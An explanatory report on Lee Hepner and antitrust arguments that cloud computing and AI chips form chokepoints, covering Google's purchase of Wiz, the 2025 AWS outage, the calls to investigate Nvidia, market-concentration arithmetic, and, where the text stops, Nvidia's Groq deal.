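# Lee Hepner on cloud computing and AI chips as a chokepoint

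## Who Lee Hepner is and what the chokepoint argument says

Lee Hepner is a California antitrust lawyer and Senior Legal Counsel at the American Economic Liberties Project (AELP), a US group that campaigns against monopoly. According to his undated AELP staff biography, *Lee Hepner*, he started out in civil litigation, representing plaintiffs in labor and First Amendment cases, and has worked in and out of government for the last decade on policies about corporate power. An older biography, ProMarket's *Lee Hepner*, gives his title as "Legal Counsel" and lists an article in which he and William J. McGee argued for regulating airlines again. He still held the senior post on July 22, 2026, when AELP quoted him at length in a press release, *The CA Chamber of Commerce is Spending Millions On a Misinformation Campaign* (2026).

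Most of Hepner's work has little to do with AI. It bears on AI through the idea of a chokepoint, a stage of supply that rivals cannot avoid and that one or a few firms control. Antitrust campaigners apply the idea to cloud computing (renting computers over the internet) and to the specialized chips that AI runs on. They argue that whoever controls these has power over who can build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Hepner's clearest statement on the subject, from March 2025, is about Google's purchase of the cloud security company Wiz. Much of the rest of the case comes from AELP, coalitions it has joined and other groups with similar aims, rather than from Hepner himself.

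The American Economic Liberties Project (AELP) wants businesses large and small to succeed on the merits of their ideas and work, and it wants wealth spread widely enough that political power is too. In July 2026, its press page covered casino-hotel pricing software, a television merger and insulin prices. AELP also applauded New York's statewide pause on new hyperscale, or very large, data centers. That position is in slight tension with the chokepoint argument, since a pause on building also protects companies that already have data centers.

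Hepner's best-documented statement on AI policy opposes a federal ban on state AI regulation and does not mention chips or cloud computing. On May 14, 2025, a House committee advanced a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state and local regulation of AI and automated decision-making. In the American Economic Liberties Project's *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025), Hepner called it a "sweeping and reckless attempt to shield" some of the world's largest corporations from accountability. He named the health insurer UnitedHealth Group and RealPage, which sells rent-pricing software, alongside the Big Tech firms. He said the ban would block laws protecting children from addictive algorithms and workers from abusive quotas, and would protect algorithmic price fixing while the Justice Department was trying to stop it. The Senate dropped the ban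 that July. His concern there was how large firms use AI, whereas the chokepoint argument is about who has access to it. Both reflect his view that states should be free to act against powerful companies while Congress is deadlocked.

### From chips to products

The AI supply chain runs from chips through cloud computing and AI models to the products people use. Nvidia leads the chip stage with about 70 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Its share is under pressure because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta now design chips for their own workloads. Forecasts put 2026 shipment growth at 44.6 percent for such custom chips and 16.1 percent for the general-purpose processors that Nvidia sells. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the custom chips and also makes Nvidia's. TSMC is therefore a chokepoint too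 by the definition above, and breaking up American companies would not remove it.

The hyperscalers are the companies that rent out cloud computing on the largest scale. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports figures from the analysts at Synergy Research Group for the third quarter of 2026: Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26 percent of the world market, Microsoft Azure 19 percent and Google Cloud 16 percent. No other company had more than 4 percent. A year earlier the three had 29, 20 and 13 percent. Google's gain offset Amazon's loss, so the combined share of the three fell only from 62 to 61 percent. The whole market grew by 55 percent over that year, to $168 billion a quarter.

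Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. At the product stage, Microsoft is adding AI to its existing office software, Google to its search engine and Meta to its advertising.

Several of these companies appear more than once because they are vertically integrated, meaning that each owns several stages of the same supply chain. Google, the clearest example, designs its own chips, called TPUs, rents out computing, trains the Gemini models and uses them in search. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Google held more AI computing than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of the TPUs. Amazon designs chips, runs the largest cloud, makes some models of its own and has invested in Anthropic. Microsoft has a cloud, a model-building division and a long financial tie to OpenAI. Model developers have also started to move into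 cloud computing. Anthropic and SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI in 2026, both entered Synergy's top ten cloud providers that autumn, with shares of 2 and 3 percent.

### The argument in four steps

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, made the case in detail in 2025. Its reasoning comes down to this:

1. Frontier models need great quantities of computing, first to train them and then to answer every query.
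2. A few firms supply most of that computing.
3. Those firms also compete with their customers, or invest in them.
4. They can therefore set the terms on which anyone else enters the market.

AI developers need computing now, but people dispute how long that will last. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the computing cost, and Nvidia's stock fell by nearly 17 percent. The AI Now Institute replied that cutting-edge work still takes enormous resources, and that cheaper AI leads people to use more of it (economists call this the Jevons paradox). On this view, cloud companies benefit either way, because they control the supply when computing is scarce and their costs fall when it is plentiful. This is a reasonable prediction about cloud profits, but it gives less support to the chokepoint argument, which is about whether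 newcomers can enter the market. If a newcomer can build a good model with less computing, the barrier to entry is lower, however much money Microsoft later makes from the queries.

Supply is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The data don't cover every chip owner, and this group is wider than the three big cloud providers, but the trend is fairly clear. Epoch AI also estimates that the same five companies accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its flagship AI chips in 2023–2025. Nvidia is therefore selling to companies that are designing replacements for its chips, and each side has leverage over the other.

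That suppliers compete with their customers needs no estimate, since Google sells Gemini and also rents computing to Anthropic. The investments are public too.

The last step of the argument, from owning most of a resource to having power over others, is an inference. It holds only if the owner is both able and willing to use that power. Campaigners fear foreclosure, which means denying or degrading rivals' access to an input or to customers so that they compete less well. A hyperscaler can do this only if the rival has nowhere else to go. It will want to only if its own products would gain more than it loses in rent. Suppose it makes a profit of $1 million a year from renting to a model developer and $500 a year on each customer of its own AI product. Turning the developer away then pays only if more than 2,000 of the developer's customers switch to the hyperscaler's product, and fewer than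 that may switch if they have several other products to choose from. A cloud firm that has invested in one developer also has less reason to harm that developer and more reason to harm the developer's competitors.

The evidence on ability is mixed. The AI Now Institute observed that partnerships between hyperscalers and developers were moving from exclusivity toward mutual dependence, which suggests that neither side dictates terms. But it also argued that newer cloud companies were less independent than they seemed, and gave the example of CoreWeave, an Nvidia-backed firm that was deep in debt and relied almost entirely on large customers such as Microsoft. CoreWeave has grown a great deal since. In the third quarter of 2025 its cloud revenue was well over a billion dollars, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*.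 Its 2 percent share a year later implies revenue above $3 billion. But Synergy's chief analyst, whom Haranas quotes, expects many of the newcomers to struggle for profit and some to merge.

### What the law requires

Federal law offers two main ways to challenge a chokepoint. One is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolization. A firm does not violate it just by being large. A plaintiff has to show that the firm has monopoly power in some market and gained or kept that power by excluding rivals rather than by offering something better. A paper from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, makes a similar point by citing Theodore Roosevelt, who opposed the trusts of his day because they replaced competition with coercion.

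Skadden's *Proposed California Antitrust Legislation Could Significantly Broaden State’s Antitrust Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, mentions pricing strategies, distribution choices and refusals to deal with a competitor as forms the conduct can take. A refusal to deal, such as a hyperscaler refusing to rent to a rival model developer, is the clearest example of the chokepoint concern. It is also one of the hardest claims to win in federal court, because the Supreme Court's *Trinko* decision of 2004 left firms with only a narrow duty to do business with their rivals. Federal courts also seldom find monopoly power in a firm with less than half of its market, which is a serious obstacle to a Section 2 case against AWS, at 26 percent, but a much smaller one to a case against Nvidia.

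Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers mergers and acquisitions. The government need not prove that harm has already happened, only that the effect of a deal "may be substantially to lessen competition." AELP relied on this standard in a 2022 brief, listed on Hepner's publications page, that supported the Justice Department's appeal after a district court let U.S. Sugar buy its rival Imperial Sugar. Section 7 applies to purchases of shares as well as whole companies, except shares held solely as an investment, so a cloud firm's stake in an AI developer can fall within it. Neither Section 7 nor any other merger law covers internal growth, which is how Amazon built most of AWS.

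California has since added its own route, the COMPETE Act, which Hepner helped draft, according to the newsletter economicpopulist (2026) in *Weekly Rewind*. Dillard (2026), in *Newsom signs California antitrust law targeting dominant companies*, reported on September 30, 2026, that the governor had signed it despite business groups' worries about litigation and costs. The law firm Wiley explains in *California Enacts COMPETE Act, Extending Reach of State Antitrust Enforcement* that the new law covers a monopolist acting alone, which the state's older antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, did not.

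How far the bill departs from federal law is disputed. In April, Skadden warned that it could make state claims much more favorable to plaintiffs. By July, after amendments, the American Economic Liberties Project said the bill mirrored federal law almost word for word, with an exemption for small businesses and a requirement to prove both market power and anticompetitive conduct. The group also said federal rulings would guide California courts without binding them. That may matter most in a chokepoint case, because a state judge could treat a refusal to deal more strictly than *Trinko* allows.

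### How concentrated the two markets are

Regulators measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the squares, so that a pure monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal firms score 100. The shares that Haranas reports for cloud computing in the third quarter of 2026 give the following:

| Provider | Share (%) | Points |
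|---|---|---|
| AWS | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft Azure | 19 | 361 |
| Google Cloud | 16 | 256 |
| Alibaba and Oracle | 4 each | 32 |
| SpaceX/xAI | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1 each | 12 |
| Total | about 90 | 1,358 |

The remaining tenth of the market belongs to firms too small to add ten points, so the index stands at roughly 1,360. That is below the threshold for a highly concentrated market in both the Justice Department and FTC's 2023 Merger Guidelines (1,800) and the 2010 version (2,500).

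For AI chips, Nvidia's 70 percent share alone contributes 4,900 points. The total would stay near 4,900 if many small firms split the other 30 percent, and would be 5,800 if one firm held all of it. Either total is far above both thresholds. Nvidia's share would be even higher if the count included only chips that anyone can buy, not those that Google or Amazon design for themselves.

However, these thresholds are tests for mergers, and a high score is not itself illegal. Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume harm when a merger raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a share over 30 percent. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. If AWS bought CoreWeave, the index would rise by 2 × 26 × 2, or 104 points, to about 1,460, and the merged firm would have a 28 percent share, so neither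 presumption would apply. Triggering one would take a merger on the scale of Microsoft's and Google's clouds, which would raise the index by 608 points to nearly 1,970. The index for chips is extremely high, but these tests don't apply without a merger, so a Section 2 case against Nvidia has to be based on its conduct, which has prompted calls since 2024 to investigate the company.

Vertical deals do not change the index. When a hyperscaler buys a security company or a stake in a model developer, its share of the cloud market stays the same. Anyone challenging such a deal therefore has to show foreclosure directly.

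Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Synergy's figures cover every kind of rented infrastructure, including the ordinary servers behind websites and payroll systems. A developer training a frontier model needs large clusters of AI chips, which fewer companies may supply. If the five companies in Epoch AI's estimate held equal parts of their 71 percent, they would contribute about 1,010 points, and the true figure is higher because Google is ahead of the others. But that estimate measures chip ownership, so it includes chips that the owners use themselves and outside developers cannot rent.

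Without a high index, the case against the cloud companies relies on vertical integration and the cost of leaving. Roslyn Layton, a researcher at Aalborg University, points out in ProMarket that customers can in theory spread their work over several clouds, but many small and mid-sized firms lack the technical staff, governance systems and money to do so. She was writing about outages, and her point applies less well to the big AI developers, which can afford engineers and already deal with more than one cloud. But for a startup that has built everything on one provider's tools, a supplier with 26 percent of the world market may be the only practical option. Proving that would require evidence about contracts and the cost of moving, which market shares do not provide.

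## Cloud computing from 2023 to 2026: AI partnerships, Google's purchase of Wiz and the AWS outage

In December 2023 AELP and ten other groups asked the White House to do more to stop the largest technology companies from dominating AI. Their letter, which the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published, went to Lael Brainard, who headed the White House's National Economic Council and Competition Council. AELP signed as an organization, and Hepner's name is not on the letter.

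The groups welcomed President Biden's recent executive order on AI but thought it did too little about competition. They argued that the high cost of AI infrastructure already gave the big companies an advantage, and that the companies were adding to it by buying AI startups and taking minority stakes in other developers. They cited Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and the stakes of Google and Amazon in Anthropic. The groups called these "efforts to control AI companies" and asked the administration to explore several tools, including structural separation, which bars a company that controls one stage of supply from owning businesses that depend on it.

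They did not explain how a minority stake would give control. Control could come through the cloud contract, since the investor is often also the developer's supplier. The FTC began to look into such arrangements in January 2024, a month after the letter. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), the agency used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it collect information for a study rather than to bring a case. The FTC (2025) published the staff report on January 17, 2025. According to a newsletter from Discourse Magazine, the staff described discounts and contract terms that encouraged developers to concentrate their spending on a single cloud. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who later became the agency's chair, dissented in part.

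Such discounts lower a developer's costs but make it harder for other cloud companies to win the developer's business. Whether they amount to control depends on the case. Amazon and Google compete in cloud computing, so each has a reason to resist terms that would tie Anthropic to the other. OpenAI was a better example of what the groups feared, because it had one dominant cloud partner in 2023.

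### Hepner on Google and Wiz

On March 18, 2025, Google announced that it would buy Wiz for $32 billion, its largest acquisition. Hepner responded the same day in the American Economic Liberties Project's *DOJ Must Block Court-Declared Monopolist Google's $32 Billion Power Grab for Wiz* (2025).

Wiz makes software that finds security weaknesses in a company's cloud systems. Many large businesses use more than one cloud, and Wiz lets them monitor all their clouds in one place. AELP said Wiz worked with six of the ten largest cloud services, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and Alibaba. Wiz had started only in 2020, but its customers already included the US Navy and 40 percent of the Fortune 100. Google was paying 64 times Wiz's annual recurring revenue, which had reached $500 million.

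Hepner said Google was again using its enormous wealth to "seize a choke point", this time in cloud security, which he described as one of the fastest-growing parts of the tech industry. He thought the most likely result was a less secure internet for businesses of all sizes and every end user. He also expected Google to use Wiz "to bend the future of cloud computing to its own rules." AELP added that Google would be buying its way into a leading position in cloud security.

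Hepner did not say why cloud security was a chokepoint. SOMO, a research group that opposed the deal, gave a fuller explanation in *Google to absorb a key player in cloud security*. It argued that Wiz had a neutral view across competing clouds, and that Google could align Wiz's products and plans with its own cloud strategy. This worry is reasonable, but it doesn't quite make Wiz a chokepoint, because Amazon can run a cloud without Wiz and Amazon's customers can buy security software from someone else. The connection to AI, which Hepner did not draw, is also indirect. Model developers rent from the same clouds, so anything that moves customers to Google Cloud strengthens a company that also makes Gemini.

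Hepner predicted that the merger would "not pass muster with the administration's new crop of antitrust enforcers." Google had reportedly agreed to pay Wiz $3.2 billion if the deal failed, and he took the size of this "break up" fee as a sign that Wiz's executives expected trouble.

The fee was weak evidence for this. Wiz had good reason to want protection, since it could lose customers and staff during a long review that ended in failure. Techzine (2026) reports that Wiz had also turned down $23 billion from Google in 2024 because the two sides could not agree on whether it would remain a separate unit. But Google had to accept the fee too. If it had put the chance of failure at one half, its expected loss would have been $1.6 billion, so its agreement suggests that it thought the risk was much smaller.

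Google's legal record gave Hepner better grounds. In December 2023 a jury found against it over Android app distribution, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled that it was a monopolist in search. Those decisions gave enforcers good reason to be suspicious of Google, but did not establish that it had market power in cloud computing.

### Would it pay Google to degrade Wiz?

The foreclosure concern is that Google would make Wiz work less well on rival clouds to move customers to Google Cloud. Suppose, purely for illustration, that degrading Wiz on AWS and Azure costs Google $200 million a year in Wiz sales. At an 80 percent profit margin, Google loses $160 million in profit. If it earns a 20 percent margin on cloud computing, it needs $800 million a year in new cloud revenue to break even (160 ÷ 0.2), or four dollars for each dollar of lost Wiz sales.

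$800 million is a small sum for Google, less than 1 percent of Google Cloud's yearly revenue at the rate implied by its market share in late 2026. But it would have to come from customers who would rather change their cloud than their security software. Moving to another cloud is slow and expensive, as campaigners against the hyperscalers often point out, and replacing Wiz is probably easier. If so, most customers would keep AWS and drop Wiz, leaving Google worse off. Lock-in makes the big clouds powerful, but it also makes this kind of foreclosure less profitable.

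Google could do something less obvious, such as releasing new Wiz features on its own cloud first. If that cost only $20 million in Wiz sales, the break-even point would fall to $80 million. This tactic could also influence where customers put new work, which they can place on any cloud without moving anything. The more plausible danger is therefore a gradual tilt toward Google, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

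Defenders of the deal pointed to Google's weak position in the cloud. RealClearMarkets' *The DOJ's Misguided Attack On Google's Wiz Acquisition* put its share at 12 percent, far behind Amazon and Microsoft, and argued that blocking the purchase would cement their dominance. Microsoft already built its own security tools into Azure, and Google had promised to keep Wiz working with competitors' clouds. In *The Economic Danger Of Regulators Disallowing Google's Wiz Purchase*, Steidler also expected the deal to increase competition and protect companies and government agencies from cyberattacks.

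With its small, third-place share of the market, Google has less power over customers. But most of the customers it could win are on other clouds, so it also has more to gain by drawing them away. The promise matters more than Google's share, because the RealClearMarkets article conceded that restricting competitors' access to Wiz could be anticompetitive. Microsoft's bundling does suggest that Google needed a better security product to compete, but it also made an independent supplier like Wiz more valuable to customers who didn't want to buy security from their cloud company.

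Economists have a stricter test for this sort of concern. Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025), in *Google's hidden empire*, trace it to a 2008 article by economists connected to the FTC, who listed five conditions that must all hold before a firm can profitably extend its power from one market, A, into another, B:

1. The firm has substantial market power in A.
2. It can commit to bundling the two products, for instance by integrating them so closely that separating them would be very costly.
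3. B has large economies of scale, so that competitors who lose sales face much higher unit costs.
4. The two products are not strong complements. If they are, the firm does better when B is competitive, because cheap B raises demand for A.
5. Producers of B cannot easily enter A.

If A is cloud security and B is cloud computing, the Wiz deal seems to meet only the third condition clearly. Cloud security is a strong complement to the cloud, and Amazon and Microsoft already sell their own. Blankertz and her coauthors think the test itself is flawed. Their main evidence is DoubleClick, an advertising technology company that Google bought after the FTC cleared the deal in 2007 and the European Commission did so in 2008. The Commission had reasoned that bundling DoubleClick with Google's search advertising would lose money. Google later combined DoubleClick with its own ad exchange and favored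 its own services, and in April 2025 a US court found that it had willfully acquired and maintained monopoly power.

Google's purchase of DoubleClick is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about what a merged company will find profitable. But it is a single case, picked with hindsight, and Google was far stronger in online advertising then than it was in cloud computing in 2025. Blankertz also works for Rebalance Now, a group that campaigned against the Wiz deal.

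### Clearance, and the evidence since

Hepner's prediction was wrong. The US Justice Department completed its review in November 2025, according to Verdict, and the European Commission approved the deal on February 10, 2026. *Google Completes $32 Billion Acquisition of Wiz* (2026), by Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that advised Google, lists unconditional clearances in the US, the EU, Australia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye. Google completed the purchase on March 11, 2026.

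Among these sources, only the European Commission's *Commission approves Google's acquisition of Wiz* (2026) gives a regulator's reasons in any detail. The Commission considered what would happen if Google bundled Wiz with its other products, or if Wiz stopped working with other clouds, and found that customers could switch to several credible competitors. It also considered whether Google would gain sensitive information about other cloud companies through Wiz. It concluded that the data was not commercially sensitive and that other security firms could generally get it too. Reuters' *Google secures EU antitrust approval for $32 billion Wiz acquisition* (2026) quoted the EU's antitrust chief, Teresa Ribera, who stressed that Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud infrastructure.

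This is real evidence against the choke point claim, since the Commission consulted both customers and competitors and found that customers had alternatives to Wiz. It is weaker evidence against Hepner's other fears. The Commission found that customers could leave if Google didn't treat all clouds equally, but it did not find that Google would treat them equally. It also attached no conditions to the merger, so it cannot enforce Google's promise to support other clouds as a term of the approval.

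Five civil society groups objected in the Open Markets Institute's *European Civil Society Organisations Condemn Clearance of Google's Acquisition of Wiz*. They argued that a first-phase review, which normally lasts 25 working days, was too short for such a deal, and that the Commission had relied too much on market shares and prices. They also said that competition from AWS and Azure would not protect smaller cloud providers, which rely on neutral security suppliers to appeal to the same customers. The Commission's published reasons do not address smaller providers separately, so this last objection remains unanswered.

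So far there is no sign that Google has cut its competitors off from Wiz. When the deal closed, Google (2026) repeated that Wiz would remain available on AWS, Azure and Oracle Cloud. Techzine reported that at Google's cloud conference that spring, Wiz added support for Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce's tools for building AI agents. Nearly six months after the closing, Wiz said it was still a multicloud platform and had 300 integrations with other products, with OpenAI and Anthropic among the recent additions. Its researchers have kept publishing security flaws, including one in Amazon's coding assistant, which is hard to reconcile with Hepner's expectation of a less secure internet.

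Most of this evidence comes from Google and Wiz, and it covers less than a year. A list of supported products would not show whether features arrive later or work worse on AWS. Google Cloud gained three points of market share in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but Google owned Wiz for only about half of that time, and demand for AI computing was growing quickly. A comparison of Wiz's release dates, prices and customer losses on each cloud over several years would be better evidence.

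### The AWS outage

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a failure at AWS disrupted services around the world. CyberScoop's *With each cloud outage, calls for government action grow louder* attributes it to a software bug involving DynamoDB, an AWS database service, and the efforts to repair it. Services in the Northern Virginia region that depended on DynamoDB were down for 15 hours. The outage hit at least hundreds of companies, including Robinhood, Salesforce and Epic Games, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025). Azure also had an outage just over a week later, after a mistaken configuration change.

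AELP joined Public Citizen, the Tech Oversight Project and other groups in a letter asking Ferguson, by then the FTC's chair, for a "market structure review" of the leading cloud companies. The letter had 15 signatories, according to the Demand Progress Education Fund's *Cloudflare Outage Shows How Monopoly Power Threatens the Internet* (2025). In the request, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *Cloudflare Outage Ruin Your Morning?* (2025), the groups asked the agency to examine how far finance, telecommunications and government depended on any single provider, and then to act to diversify the industry. They also claimed that the companies' "use of monopoly power to stifle competition" was making whole industries fragile.

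That claim combines two problems. Many customers depend on a supplier that may fail, and a supplier may be able to shut out its competitors. The outage is evidence of only the first. Amazon gained nothing from it, and a bug can take down a company that has never mistreated a competitor. On November 18, 2025, for example, an oversized configuration file crashed the systems of Cloudflare, which protects about a fifth of all websites, and took ChatGPT offline. Cloudflare does not make a frontier model and had no reason to want ChatGPT to fail.

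The remedies differ as well. Suppose 100 companies use one cloud that fails for a day every two years. If they split equally among five clouds that each fail just as often, each failure stops 20 companies instead of 100, but there are five times as many failures, so the average company loses the same amount of time. Diversification would keep all the companies from stopping at once, which may well be worth paying for, but it would not make any one company's service more reliable.

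It could even make service worse, if smaller clouds fail more often. Nicholas Weaver, a network security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, considered six hours of downtime every two or more years close to perfect, and put it at 99.99 percent uptime. Six hours in two years is actually 99.97 percent, and the 15 hours of this outage would be 99.91 percent over the same period. Even so, few companies could do as well on their own. Meredith Whittaker, the head of the messaging app Signal, accepted that such services need very expensive infrastructure, but asked how the world had reached a point where there was "no realistic alternative" to the hyperscalers.

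Her question connects the two problems. A customer that cannot afford to leave AWS has to put up with its failures, and would also have to accept higher prices or worse terms. The FTC (2023) had addressed competition and security together at a public panel on cloud computing in May 2023, while its staff was collecting comments on the industry's business practices. To show exclusion, though, the agency would need evidence of what Amazon did to keep customers or block competitors, which an outage report does not contain.

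The FTC did not respond when CyberScoop asked for comment on the letter, and it does not appear to have announced the review that the groups wanted. It has been more active on Microsoft. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026) reported in February that the agency had sent at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors formal demands for information about licensing and other practices. The demands were part of an existing investigation into whether Microsoft illegally monopolizes parts of business computing. That investigation concerns the exclusion of competitors, and the reporting does not connect it to the outage or the letter.

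The European Commission has come closer to reviewing the whole market. In November 2025 it opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places extra duties on the largest platforms. On June 25, 2026, it provisionally concluded that they should, according to its *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It cited high switching costs and said that the two companies' AI tools and partnerships had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud. This supports part of what AELP and its allies wrote in 2023, although the Commission was concerned with how AI partnerships strengthen a cloud company, while the groups were concerned with how cloud companies might control AI developers.

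The proposed designations leave out Google Cloud, which is consistent with the Commission's view of the Wiz deal four months earlier. Stan (2026) reported in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* that a decision was in draft, but the Commission did not issue one that month. Pritchard (2026) reported in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* that, as of December 6, the Commission had not announced the designations, though unnamed sources still expected them. Amazon and Microsoft will have six months to comply once it does.

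## AI chips from 2024 to 2026: the calls to investigate Nvidia and what followed

Cloud customers can choose among three large suppliers, but in 2024 most buyers of AI chips had only one, Nvidia. On July 30, 2024, ten groups wrote to Jonathan Kanter, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, supporting an investigation of the company. Fortune (2024) named two of them, the Demand Progress Education Fund and the Tech Oversight Project. AELP did not sign, although it had joined the letter to the White House about AI seven months earlier. It also did not sign a December 2024 letter in which nine groups urged state attorneys general to act against Nvidia. Hepner is not known to have commented publicly on Nvidia. These groups and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wrote to Kanter on September 5, 2024, made the case against the company.

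In July the groups accused Nvidia of deciding who got scarce chips, charging premium prices and using access to chips to win stakes in AI companies. They also said its contracts kept customers from dealing with competitors, but their source for this was an article about a marketing program for gaming graphics cards. The December letter cited four lawsuits as signs of anticompetitive behavior, but only one, by a startup called Xockets, was about competition. The others concerned a trademark, trade secrets and copyright. Both letters made a better case that Nvidia was dominant than that it had broken the law.

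### The alleged conduct

More specific allegations came from Nvidia's competitors and from people close to the investigation. King and Nylen (2024) reported in *Nvidia slapped with subpoena as legal challenges mount* that antitrust officials worried Nvidia was penalizing buyers who did not use its AI chips exclusively. KitGuru's *Nvidia reportedly faces US antitrust probe following complaints* describes one alleged penalty, in which Nvidia charged customers more for networking gear, which links chips into a cluster, if they planned to use another company's chips.

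Such a penalty could be very effective because it falls most heavily on small first orders, which a new supplier needs to get started. Suppose a customer needs 1,000 chips and $5 million of Nvidia networking gear, and wants to try 100 chips from AMD, Nvidia's main competitor. If Nvidia responds by raising its networking price by 20 percent, the trial costs the customer an extra $1 million, or $10,000 per AMD chip. If the customer bought 500 AMD chips, the same surcharge would be $2,000 per chip. To win in court, a plaintiff would need contracts or price records showing that the surcharge depended on buying from competitors, and evidence that it closed off a substantial part of the market. An ordinary volume discount can look much the same and is usually legal.

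Preferential supply is harder to challenge. Warren wrote that Nvidia's "opaque and preferential allocation" was starving startups of the chips they needed. But American Action Forum's *The DOJ and Nvidia* lists a complaint that Nvidia gives priority to customers who can use its chips immediately, and this is a sensible way to ration them, since chips are useless while they wait for a data center to get electricity. Federal law gives suppliers wide freedom to choose their customers, so a plaintiff would probably have to show that Nvidia attached a condition to its sales, such as a promise not to buy from AMD.

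Investigators also asked about hardware bundling, according to Reuters' sources (New Straits Times, 2024). Daniel Hanley of the Open Markets Institute, quoted in Bloomberg's *How the AI Boom Created the Most Valuable Monopolies in History*, said that Nvidia's bundling created a "walled garden" that squeezed out competition. To prove tying, the legal term for this practice, a plaintiff has to show that the two products are separate, that the seller has market power in one, that it forced customers to take the other as well, and that this affected a substantial amount of business. Nvidia could argue that a rack of chips, cables and software is a single product, as a car is. The argument would be weaker if customers regularly asked to buy the parts separately.

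The last complaint is about CUDA, the software that programmers use to write code for Nvidia's chips. A company that has built its systems on CUDA has to rewrite and retest much of its code to move to other chips. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argued that Nvidia uses CUDA to tie its hardware and software together and to make it harder for competitors to enter the market. Owning popular software is legal, so a plaintiff would need to identify something Nvidia did to obstruct switching. A license term against running CUDA programs on other chips might qualify. The plaintiff would also have to separate the effect of Nvidia's conduct from the effect of the work programmers have chosen to put into CUDA over many years.

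Nvidia responded that it "wins on merit" through decades of investment and innovation and that it obeys the law, Fortune reported in August 2024. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Antitrust abuse threatens America's AI dominance* also credits Nvidia's superior chips, which were designed for gaming and turned out, almost by accident, to suit AI. Having better products is the right kind of defense under Section 2, but it doesn't answer the claim about networking prices, because a company can have the best chips and still punish customers for trying competitors' chips. Warren and Blumenthal quote Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that "even when the competitor's chips are free, it's not cheap enough." If that was true, Nvidia had little need to penalize anyone, which would make any penalty harder to explain.

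### The 2024 inquiry and the disputed subpoena

On September 3, 2024, King and Nylen reported that the Justice Department had sent subpoenas to Nvidia and other companies, after earlier sending them questionnaires. The next day, Nvidia said it had checked with the department and had not received a subpoena, but would be happy to answer regulators' questions.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ* concluded that the company was not formally under investigation. Nvidia's denial does not establish this, because the department can investigate a company for months before demanding anything from it. In civil antitrust cases, the department also usually obtains documents through a "civil investigative demand," which is legally binding but is not called a subpoena. If Nvidia had received such a demand, both its denial and the substance of the original report could be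 true. The inquiry continued, and two years later *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) described it as a years-long investigation that was still under way.

### Nvidia's investment in OpenAI

In September 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. By March 2026 Nvidia had committed $30 billion. It was also making many other investments. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026 it bought $17.5 billion of shares and other securities in private companies, up from $1.5 billion the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026).

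Critics call some of these deals circular because Nvidia invests in a customer that then buys its chips. That is mainly a worry for investors, who may overestimate the demand for chips. The worry about competition is that Nvidia might favor a customer it partly owns. Demand Progress warned that the OpenAI deal hurt every company except the two partners and could leave everyone else at their mercy.

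Nvidia's incentives differ from Google's in the Wiz deal. Google would lose sales if it made Wiz work less well on other clouds, but while chips are scarce, Nvidia would lose nothing at first by favoring OpenAI. If it took 10,000 chips meant for a startup and sold them to OpenAI at the same price, its revenue would not change, and it would gain from any resulting rise in the value of its OpenAI shares, so even a small stake could lead it to favor OpenAI.

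In the long run Nvidia has a good reason not to do this. Its biggest customers are designing their own chips, so it needs many other buyers, and if there were only one or two strong model developers, they could bargain harder over prices. Nvidia has also invested in Anthropic, so the developers with the most to fear are those it has not invested in. Warren and Blumenthal wrote that regulators had investigated whether Nvidia gave priority to companies it partly owned, but their source was a newspaper opinion article. Allocation records would settle the question, but they are not public.

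### The Groq deal

On December 24, 2025, Nvidia and the chip startup Groq announced what critics call a reverse acquihire, in which a company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the startup. Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Nvidia received a non-exclusive license to the technology and hired Groq's founder and chief executive, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. The senators give the price as $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives it as $17 billion.

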